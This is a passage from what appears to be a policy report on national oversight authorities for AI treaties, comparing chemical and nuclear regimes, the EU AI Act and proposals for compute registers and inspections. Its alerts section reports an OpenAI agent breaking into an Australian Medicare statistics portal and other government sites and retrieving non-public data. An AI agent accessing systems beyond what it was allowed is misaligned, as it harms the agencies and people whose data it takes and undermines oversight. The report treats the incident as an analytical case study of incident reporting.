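The IAEA's record is similar. Its Statute allows members to suspend a state that persistently breaks its safeguards agreement, and its Board has formally found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach. Those cases concerned undeclared nuclear work or obstructed inspections, not merely a failure to set up an SSAC.

### How high to set the bar

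A treaty could set an entry test, such as complete laws or a passing audit score. Two well-known positions in international law scholarship are relevant to whether it should.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually intend to keep their treaties, and fail mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity, or the changes take time. Punishment is a poor remedy for any of these problems, so a treaty body should clarify the rules, collect information and help governments that fall behind. On this view, a low bar for membership is sensible because it brings in weak states and gives the treaty body somebody to train.

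George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is generally high but thought this was mainly because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. They measured the depth of a treaty by how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done. As a treaty becomes deeper, governments gain more by breaking it, so the threat of punishment has to grow. In a later article they argued that a treaty can go deeper if it begins with a small group of committed states and admits others over time, which supports a higher bar for membership.

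According to the OPCW's figures, almost every state has taken the easy step of naming an office, while 153 have banned chemical weapons in their own law and 130 have done everything on the list. This decline seems to fit the second argument, but Chayes and Chayes would expect it too, because passing a detailed law takes more capacity than writing a letter to name an office.

The two explanations differ more clearly over rich states. If capacity were the main obstacle, wealthy countries would have finished their legislation long ago. But Andorra, Iceland, San Marino, Bahrain, Brunei and Kuwait have only some of the required provisions, while Burundi, Liberia and Mali have laws that cover all of them. The OPCW says that Andorra, Iceland and San Marino have trouble making the legislation a priority. This counts against lack of capacity as a full explanation. It doesn't fit the other side's account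 well either, since a gap in its chemical weapons law saves Iceland some parliamentary time but gives it no advantage over other states. States that neglect legislation in this way probably respond to attention as much as to threats, and a phone call from a senior colleague abroad may do more than a suspension.

The record gives the Chayeses some support. Between 2013 and 2025, with help and no penalties, the number of states with no reported law fell from 47 to 27, and the number with complete laws rose from 107 to 130, or by about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would take about 33 years to finish, and they may well be the hardest cases. Nobody has tried penalties for the initial measures, so we can't tell whether they would have worked faster. Thailand's quick reorganisation suggests that they might, but Thailand had a large tourist industry to protect and could afford a new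 regulator.

The number of states that a strict entry condition would exclude is easier to estimate. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had admitted only states with complete laws, and no government had acted differently as a result, 63 of today's members would be outside the treaty. They include 27 of the 52 African members, 18 of 56 in Asia and 15 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Syria would also have been outside in 2013, when its declared stockpile came under international control. Some governments would surely have passed the law to join, so 63 is an upper limit.

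The low bar has brought the Convention about as many members as it is likely to get soon. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025), only four states were outside the Convention in August 2025: Israel, which has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Administrative weakness might explain South Sudan's absence, and its diplomats attend OPCW meetings as observers. The other three have security reasons for staying out, which an easier form would not change.

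A treaty can also let every state join but attach conditions to the benefits. Under the Convention, the only condition is membership. Members may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, with some exceptions, and need assurances about the use of any Schedule 3 chemicals they send them. A member with no chemical weapons law faces neither restriction, so under the treaty its companies can buy these chemicals on the same terms as British or Indian ones. Aviation is stricter, because other countries can refuse a state's airlines even if it belongs to ICAO. This puts pressure on governments whose airlines fly abroad, but a country whose only international flights are on foreign carriers has much less to lose from a bad audit, and some of the weakest authorities are in such countries.

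## The national authorities required by the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the closest existing test of a duty to name AI authorities. The Act, in force since August 2024, gave the EU's 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities and report them to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Fifteen months after the deadline, most had not finished.

### Three jobs

The main authority under the Act, the market surveillance authority, comes from product safety law. Authorities of this kind remove dangerous toys and faulty heaters from sale, and under the Act they do similar work for AI systems on sale or in use.

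Each state also needs a notifying authority. Some AI systems must pass an outside test before sale, including certain biometric systems and AI components of products that already need such a test. Specialised organisations carry out these tests. The notifying authority approves and monitors those organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a public guide to the Act. The authority does not have to test any AI itself.

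One of the market surveillance authorities must also be the state's single point of contact. The page *Single Point of Contact* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes the German contact as the only one for its counterparts in the other member states and for the Commission. A letter to the contact should therefore reach an office that can also investigate companies, which few of the Resolution 1540 contacts can do.

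### What Article 70 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 70*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires the authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The authorities must also have enough staff "permanently available" who understand AI, data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law.

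Each government must review these needs every year. Every two years it must also report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and say whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where all member states sit, for discussion and possible recommendations. A government that has underfunded its authorities must therefore either admit it or defend the budget to the other member states. The chemical and nuclear agreements have no similar rule. However, Article 70 sets no minimum staffing level and does not require anyone to publish the reports.

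In practice, the independence clause in Article 70 requires fair decisions more than it requires a separate institution. A recital of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets states appoint "any kind of public entity". In June 2026 Ireland's single point of contact was its Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, and a Hungarian decree of 2025 gave market surveillance to the Minister for Enterprise Development. Enterprise ministers belong to the government and usually have the job of helping companies grow. The Act is stricter about high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, where Article 74 reserves supervision for data protection authorities or bodies that meet similar conditions.

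### Who has named an authority

The available counts differ because a government can announce an office, put it in a draft law, pass the law or notify the Commission, and each count uses a different one of these steps as its cutoff.

About a week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that 13 states had announced nothing. It found plans for the other 14, though those for Germany and Bulgaria had no official backing. Twenty-one states had not yet submitted an implementing law. Just after the deadline, *Portugal is not alone*, from the Portuguese business news site ECO, counted seven states that had appointed a regulator. In April 2026, the Commission's own list of contacts had only eight names, three of them marked as provisional.

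In the latest count, from 9 November 2026, 16 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline and still not made a final decision. Six had chosen no authority, and ten had made a provisional choice that still needed formal approval. That leaves 11 with a final decision. *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, published the count, drawing on reporting by POLITICO and confirmation from the Commission.

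| Date of count | Source | Final | Partial or provisional | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Pinto | Not counted separately | 14 with some public plan | 13 |
| Early August 2025 | ECO | 7 named a regulator | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
| April 2026 | European Commission's list | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 November 2026 | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος | 11 | 10 | 6 |

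The figure of 11 could easily be off by one or two, because some states are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute counted Hungary as finished in June because of its decree, but the November report puts it among the six with no authority, alongside Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia. The government may have changed its plans or never completed its notice to the Commission. A Danish law, in force since the day of the deadline, names the country's Agency for Digital Government. Yet *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish tabloid B.T., reported a year later that Denmark had not named its national supervisor. The law may not cover the rules that began to apply that month.

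The Act also contains an easier duty, which all 27 states had met by June 2026. Governments had to list, by November 2024, the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies. These bodies gain a right to see AI companies' documentation when their work requires it. Austria had listed 19 bodies and Belgium 20, though neither had named a market surveillance authority. Listing existing bodies takes a government little work, whereas a market surveillance authority needs powers, a budget and usually a new law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have similarly named an office quickly but taken longer to pass the law.

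### Why governments are late

Lack of capacity explains less of the delay here than it does among the poorest members of the OPCW. Austria and Belgium, for example, are rich countries with experienced regulators. Most governments have chosen to act through legislation, which takes time. Germany's cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and in June the bill still had to pass both chambers. That month, the lower house of Poland's parliament approved a law that would create a new body.

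The EU also changed the rules while governments were preparing. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, blamed these changes for part of her country's delay, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She said the necessary decisions could come early in the next parliament's term, and that she would prefer a central EU supervisor. The postponement also gave ministers a reason to put other bills first, because much of the national authorities' work would now start later.

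Germany suggested extending the deadline for setting up national supervision, or else delaying legal action against states that missed it. In comments on the amendments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported considering this suggestion further, although it had already named its own authorities. The amended Article 70 still sets the deadline at 2 August 2025.

The Commission can start an infringement procedure against a late state. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply. It can then issue a "reasoned opinion" and take the case to the Court of Justice. The Commission uses this procedure often. In September 2026 it sent such letters over EU rules on electricity, gas, money laundering, repairs and toys, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, but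 none of the cases in that report concerned the AI Act. In November Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in a letter to open formal proceedings over the Act, which suggests that it had not yet done so against most of the late states.

Even a determined Commission would need years to get a state fined. The Court can impose a fine in its first judgment when a state fails to notify the Commission of the national law that carries out a directive, but the AI Act is a regulation. The Commission would therefore have to win a first judgment and, if the state did not comply, bring a second case.

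### Cyprus and Finland

The governments that have named authorities have done so in very different ways. Cyprus gave all three jobs to its Commissioner of Communications. Finland divided market surveillance among existing regulators, including the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and the Transport and Communications Agency (Traficom), which is also the single point of contact. Finland has four notifying authorities, two of them ministries. Its law took effect in January 2026, five months after the deadline.

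Cyprus relies on one communications office, so companies there and the Commission know whom to contact. However, that office has to judge AI in hospitals, banks and lifts, where it has no experience. In Finland, the Medicines Agency can judge AI in medical devices because it already knows the devices. The Finnish arrangement requires the agencies to communicate with each other, and each needs someone who understands AI.

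That last requirement could be expensive. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, the Netherlands has proposed ten, and a Latvian report suggested 12 to 14. If Ireland had 25 people for this work, each authority would have fewer than two, yet Article 70 lists about seven areas of knowledge they would need. Ireland planned a National AI Office to coordinate its authorities from August 2026. A small country with few companies will probably find the Cypriot form easier to run, particularly if its single office can borrow experts from other regulators.

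Most of the 14 national plans that Pinto compared relied on existing institutions. They tended to assign the notifying role to a few bodies and spread market surveillance across more. Spain instead created a new supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act was final.

### How many people

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its explanatory memorandum estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time equivalent staff, depending on the structures it already had. That is 27 to 675 across the 27 member states. This wide range mostly reflects how little was known about the work at the time.

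Figures for actual authorities are scarce. Spain planned its agency with an initial staff of about 40 and a budget of about €5 million, or €125,000 a person. The Dutch government gave its Data Protection Authority an extra €1 million in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. At the Spanish cost per person, €3.6 million would pay for about 29 people.

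Both figures are above the Commission's upper limit, and the Dutch one covers only one of the ten authorities that the Netherlands has proposed. But the figures come from plans and budgets, and the two governments may not have filled every post. Some of the Dutch money also pays for work on algorithms outside the Act, and the Spanish agency has duties beyond enforcement. A large country can also reasonably exceed an average. Neither case is much help in estimating the staff needed in Malta or Estonia, where a few officials might be enough.

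The five nuclear safeguards offices in the IAEA's survey used between 0.4 and 3 FTE, so an AI authority at the bottom of the Commission's range would be about the same size. It could answer letters and handle complaints, but it could hardly have permanent expertise in every field that Article 70 lists. The governments' reports to the Commission should contain much better figures, and publishing them would help other countries that are planning an AI office.

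### Powers over companies

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the market surveillance authority a state appoints can monitor AI systems remotely, see a company's documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. Anyone can send it a complaint. Under Article 74, it can see source code only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs the code, and has found tests and documents insufficient.

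A company that hides that its chatbot is a machine, or fails to label a deepfake, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

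The Act gives the authority most of the powers in the OPCW's model decree. The authority can demand information, inspect, and punish violations, and it must protect business secrets. It does not usually license AI systems, because providers check most high-risk systems themselves before sale. It also has no international inspectors to escort, though it can propose a joint investigation with the Commission.

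The Act binds companies directly, so their duties begin even if a government is late in naming its authorities. Austrian companies have had to label their deepfakes since August 2026, although Austria had not yet named the authority that should check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, usually reaches companies only through an implementing law.

### Who supervises the developers

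The Commission, rather than these national offices, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products. It does so through its AI Office in Brussels, which has had the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand changes and issue fines since 2 August 2026.

Supervision has shifted further from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also oversees AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a Finnish company builds a customer service bot on that model, the AI Office supervises only the model, and a Finnish authority supervises the bot.

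The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

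Even the central office is small for this work. Its unit for evaluating models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is more than the Commission expected any member state to need, but they have to examine the models of the world's richest AI companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about how much computing power a company used.

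The Act makes Brussels responsible for supervising frontier AI developers, which limits the comparison with a worldwide agreement. The national authorities' record shows how quickly governments appoint regulators for chatbots, recruitment software and AI in medical devices, but it offers almost no evidence on whether one national office could supervise a frontier developer. A finance minister in Croatia or Bulgaria may also have felt less urgency about the national office, knowing that Brussels would supervise those developers.

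### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Its framework convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. Article 26 requires oversight bodies that are independent and impartial and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A state with several such bodies must help them cooperate where practicable.

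The treaty's wording is close to Article 70 of the EU AI Act, but it omits the deadline, the list of expertise and the reports on staff and money. No higher body can fine a state or take it to court. Parties report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and at intervals after that, and the conference can discuss what they have done.

The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, it had more than a dozen signatories but not enough ratifications, though the count may have changed since. The EU intends to implement the convention through the AI Act, so the Article 70 authorities will probably serve as oversight bodies for both. A member state without an Article 70 authority would then be late under both the convention and the Act.

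Critics have focused on how hard the convention would be to enforce. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that its principles were so broad and full of caveats that it was doubtful they could be enforced. She also objected to the exemption for national security and the lighter treatment of private companies. The convention applies fully to public authorities and those acting for them, but a government may choose to deal with other private companies through "other appropriate measures". The European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks the EU's own institutions, had warned in March 2024 that the convention's provisions were so general and largely declaratory that countries would apply it differently.

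The negotiators kept the wording loose because they wanted the United States, Japan and Canada to join as well as European governments, and all three signed. Some of them would probably not have signed a convention with the AI Act's fines and inspections, and the parties can add stricter protocols to a framework convention later. But an oversight body whose government has opted for "other measures" may have no authority over the companies that build the most capable systems.

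### What would carry over to a worldwide agreement

Several parts of the Act would work without the EU's institutions. Any treaty could require states to report regularly on their authority's staff and funding, and a state with 15 regulators to choose one to speak for the rest. A treaty could also copy the Act's Scientific Panel, a pool of up to 60 independent experts who help national authorities on request. According to Pinto, the panel gives every member state the same access to expertise. Such access would matter more outside Europe, where many governments have nobody who can evaluate an AI model.

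A treaty could in principle copy the Act's central supervision of the largest developers, which spares every government from building its own team of evaluators. But this would require a treaty body that companies obey. The AI Office gets its powers from a law that binds companies directly, and its staff are paid from a shared EU budget. Most treaty bodies can reach companies only through governments.

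The EU's means of putting pressure on governments would carry over least to a worldwide treaty. No worldwide court hears cases against states that fail to name an office, and no worldwide executive brings them. The EU has both, and its governments meet constantly and depend on each other's goodwill, yet 16 of its 27 members were still late after 15 months. A worldwide treaty that made the same demands with weaker enforcement would probably do worse.

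The EU also has a market of about 450 million people, so most AI companies would rather respond to its regulators than lose access to it. A country of two million people could adopt Article 70 word for word and staff its authority well, but a developer with no office, data centre or significant sales there could still ignore the authority's requests with little consequence.

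## What a minimal national AI authority would need

The size of the AI authority a country needs depends on the duties an agreement would impose. No government has joined an AI agreement with international inspectors, so those duties have to be taken from proposals. The closest official arrangement of 2026 is an alert channel that the United States and China have announced but not finished.

### Three proposals and six tasks

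*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify a country only if it has put the agreed rules into law and can reliably enforce them. The rules might require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, for companies that train on a large scale, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A national regulator would deal with the companies, which would ease the fear that foreign officials might learn company secrets. Trager and colleagues expect a single agency to work better than several, but leave the choice open. A small state could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, and would then mainly have to supply the legal penalties.

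*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and recommends a treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold, examine every model above it during development and judge whether the risk was acceptable. If the risk was unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would report how much of it their customers used to "a designated authority". The recommendations do not explain what kind of office this is or what it could demand.

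The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). It aims to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. Each party would report any training run above 10²² operations, including the code and data, before it began. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Articles IV and V set out these duties for "each Party" and mention "domestic authorities" without describing them.

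The proposals and the American-Chinese channel would together give a national office six tasks. For each task, the table lists the least legal power and independence the office would need, with an existing arrangement as precedent. The judgments are the author's own.

| Task | Least legal power | Independent of whom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send and receive incident alerts | Companies must report incidents; the office may warn other states without a minister's approval | The company or agency that had the incident | Health focal points |
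| Keep a register of large computing sites and frontier AI developers | Owners must come forward; the office may demand sales records | The sites' operators | UK chemical weapons law |
| Collect declarations | Deadlines, with fines for late or false answers | The sites' operators | National nuclear accounts |
| Admit inspectors | Entry with consent or a quick warrant | The site under inspection | UK escort teams |
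| Protect secrets | A criminal offence of unlawful disclosure | Rival companies, and ministries that could use the information | The OPCW's model decree and sample clauses |
| Refer breaches | An order to stop, and referral to prosecutors | The ministry that promotes AI | Convention on Nuclear Safety |

### Alerts: the Services Australia case

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

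| Period in 2026 | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) until OpenAI had a record of it (by 12 August) | up to 54 | Closer monitoring of agents by the developer |
| From that record until OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia (10 September) | at least 29 | A legal duty to report at once |
| From the e-mail until the Prime Minister's office heard (19 September) | 9 | An office whose job was to pass the warning on |

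The e-mail arrived at 2.42 a.m. at an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia staff checked that inbox once a day and did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. The agency also has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, but the e-mail was not sent there.

The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. That afternoon it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and at 6 p.m. it took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in the year, heard about the incident only on 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked by text message whether the agency had involved the institute.

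Staff at Services Australia had some reason to check before raising the alarm, because OpenAI had told them it had found no evidence of access to patient records and they rated the impact as low. But they could see only their own portal. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An early warning to a central office might have prompted other agencies to check their logs.

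Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also promised to use the right channels, so that several parts of a government would hear of an incident. A company can do that more easily if the government publishes a single contact address and monitors it day and night.

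The case also supports giving the contact office a little independence. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without both sides' consent. That is understandable when a breach is embarrassing, but it is a reason not to let the affected agency alone decide who else should know. An office in another department, with standing permission to warn others, would be independent enough.

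After their presidents met in September 2026, the United States and China announced a similar arrangement, a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House did not specify which government bodies would run the channel or which incidents would trigger its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The White House also gave no start date or list of what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

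On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the alert channel between the US and China would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two days later the countries were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

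In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would require both governments to first make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be a likely trigger, which would cover a breach like the one at Medicare. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, and the Medicare breach would probably fall short of that.

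### Finding the sites

A register is simple to keep once the office knows which sites belong on it. How hard those sites are to find depends mostly on the size threshold. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 H100 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Intelligence agencies can find the biggest sites from their buildings and power use. For the rest, the draft relies on domestic authorities, which can require owners to report, check distributors' sales records and interview data centre technicians. The national office therefore helps most with smaller sites, which foreign governments are least able to detect.

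The proposed thresholds differ widely. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million. A small country may have no site with $31 million worth of chips but dozens of universities, banks and companies with $500,000 worth.

The higher threshold is easier to administer but leaves a gap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips, at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to carry out 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, 200 chips would reach 10²⁴ in about two months, and 1,000 chips in about 12 days. A data centre just below the 1,000-chip limit could therefore train a model above Trager and colleagues' licensing threshold in less than two weeks. The model would still need a licence, but the data centre would not have to report the customer who trained it. Trager and colleagues recognise a related problem, that a developer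 might split a training run among several small sites, and suggest that regulators consider how close together the chips are.

Frontier AI developers are easier to list, since there are few of them and most want publicity. Connecting them to the sites they use is harder, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another. A register should therefore record who uses a large site as well as who owns it, and the office needs a law that requires cloud companies to report who uses their large sites.

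Declarations are then mostly routine. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every state with registered sites would update its list at least four times a year and report chip transfers in between. The office should not belong to a site's operator, just as nuclear plant staff should not keep the state's nuclear accounts. This could be difficult where the government's only experts on large computers work at a national supercomputing centre. Someone from the data protection office or the electricity regulator could check the centre's entry, since comparing a list of serial numbers with the chips in a room takes little expertise.

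### Inspectors, secrets and breaches

Inspectors would visit a country with no AI developer only occasionally, to check that a site holds the chips on the register and uses them as declared. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so the national office needs a list of people who can meet the team and the power to enter the site. An escort team of two officials and a borrowed technician, like the British ones, would be enough.

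A country that hosts a developer would have inspectors almost permanently, since they would approve each training run above 10²² operations on site. They would also see the company's most valuable property, its code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data from the training site and requires a log of who has looked at the data.

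Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would let only public bodies with security-cleared staff test for critical risks, which involves examining a model's inner workings. An office in a host state would need its own cleared staff, at least to talk to these testers. A light office would hold much less information, mainly the addresses and contents of a few data centres, and could probably protect it with a confidentiality law and a locked file.

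Small offices are more likely to neglect referral than any other task, because it brings them into conflict with somebody. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a small state that lets an international organisation monitor its companies would still be responsible for penalties. At minimum, the state needs a clause that makes it an offence to hide a site or ignore a notice, and a named prosecutor or regulator who has agreed to take the cases.

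In a host state, the authority would also need the power to stop a training run while others investigate. Scholefield and colleagues make states responsible for enforcing a pause, and a prosecution that begins six months after a dangerous run ends would come too late. The official who signs the order should not work for the ministry that attracts AI companies to the country, because a pause could cost a developer a great deal and the developer would be sure to complain to that ministry.

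### Two levels, with numbers

A treaty could give states either a light or a full set of duties. The light set would suit a state with no frontier AI developer and few large computing sites. It would include all six tasks, but on a scale that part-time staff could manage. A state that hosts a frontier AI developer would have the full set. The idea follows the revised small quantities protocol for nuclear material.

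Staffing depends heavily on how the office covers nights and weekends. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time official works about 1,600 of them after holidays, sickness and training. Keeping one person at a desk at all times therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,600, or about 5.5 people. An official on call can sleep, and the office loses working hours mainly through the time off it gives in return. The table is based on half an hour a day to check messages and a day off for each week on call, or about 600 hours a year.

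All the assumptions in the table are the author's own. No agreement specifies them, and the numbers of sites, alerts and visits are guesses for an imaginary country at each level.

| Task | Light set | Hours a year | Full set | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | On-call rota; 12 alerts at 10 hours each | 719 | Desk staffed day and night; 100 alerts at 20 hours each | 10,760 |
| Register | 10 sites at 10 hours; 200 hours searching for others | 300 | 60 sites at 20 hours; two people searching for others | 4,400 |
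| Declarations | Four updates per site at 2 hours; 20 chip transfers at 3 hours | 140 | Four updates per site at 3 hours; 200 transfers at 3 hours; 10 training runs at 200 hours | 3,320 |
| Inspectors | One visit, with three escorts for 24 hours each | 72 | 60 such visits; two full-time escorts at the developer's main site | 7,520 |
| Secrets | Yearly check of files and access | 80 | Two security officers | 3,200 |
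| Breaches | Two cases at 60 hours | 120 | Ten cases at 300 hours | 3,000 |
| Running the office | Treaty meetings, training, changes to the law | 320 | A director, a lawyer and an administrator | 4,800 |
| Total | | 1,751 | | 37,000 |
| Full-time equivalents | | 1.1 | | 23.1 |

Both totals fall within the European Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 staff per country under the AI Act, though that estimate covers different work. At Spain's planned cost of €125,000 a person, the light office would cost about €140,000 a year and the full one about €2.9 million.

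One person cannot be on call for all 52 weeks of the year. If each person took one week in five, the light office would need five people, four of them presumably employed elsewhere. They would most naturally come from a national cyber response team, which may already have an on-call rota. If the light office instead staffed a desk day and night, its total staffing would rise more than fivefold, to 6.2 full-time equivalents, to handle about one alert a month.

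The full set would probably need fewer staff than the total suggests, because desk staff could check declarations during quiet night shifts, so some of the 5.5 posts there would absorb other work. But the total leaves out testing the models. The EU AI Office's unit for this has 36 people, and adding a team of that size would bring the total to about 59.

The size threshold for registered sites could change the figures more than any of these assumptions. If a lower threshold multiplied the number of sites by ten, from 10 to 100 in the small country and from 60 to 600 in the host state, the light office would grow to about 2.1 full-time equivalents. The full office would grow to about 34 if it still made 60 visits a year, to sites chosen at random, or 58 if it visited every site. Random visits to a tenth of the sites would miss most cheats in any one year, but an operator can't know whether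 its site will be visited, and nuclear inspectors also rely on sampling.

### Where the division breaks down

The light set would have given Australia everything a contact office needed in the Medicare case: an address, a rota, a list of agencies to call and permission to call them. But it would not have shortened the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to report. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI has said it would welcome, according to Information Age. An American company might ignore such a law in a smaller country that offered it less business. The smaller country's best protection would be a reporting duty in the developer's own country and an office there that forwarded the alert. A light office therefore depends on full offices abroad to learn of incidents.

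A country with no developer of its own can also rent space to one. For example, a foreign company might train its largest model in a single data centre in a small state with cheap electricity. By the definition above, that state would have the light set of duties, although its one site would matter more to other governments than most sites in a host state.

The remedy is to tie the heavier duties to the site. If inspectors visited that data centre every month, its customer trained four models a year above the threshold, and a half-time security officer looked after the secrets, the work would add about 2,460 hours and bring the office to about 2.6 full-time equivalents, again on the author's assumptions. A state could also ask the treaty body to do the technical work, as Trager and colleagues suggest, and keep responsibility for escorting inspectors and punishing violations.

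Finally, a country can move from one level to the other quickly. A state with a light office could approve a large data centre, and the office would have neither the staff nor the law to supervise it when it opened. An AI agreement could copy the early notice requirement in the revised small quantities protocol and apply it when a government or company decides to build a site above a certain size. The treaty body should receive the notice well before any chips arrive at the site, because a small ministry may need a year or more to pass regulations and find a second official.

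### AI safety institutes as candidates

A government that already has an AI safety or security institute may see little point in another office. According to Scholefield and colleagues, in early 2025 there were institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official one, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that shared the functions. Most countries had none, so they would have to decide which existing office could take on the light set of duties. Triolo thought the staff for the American-Chinese channel could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators.

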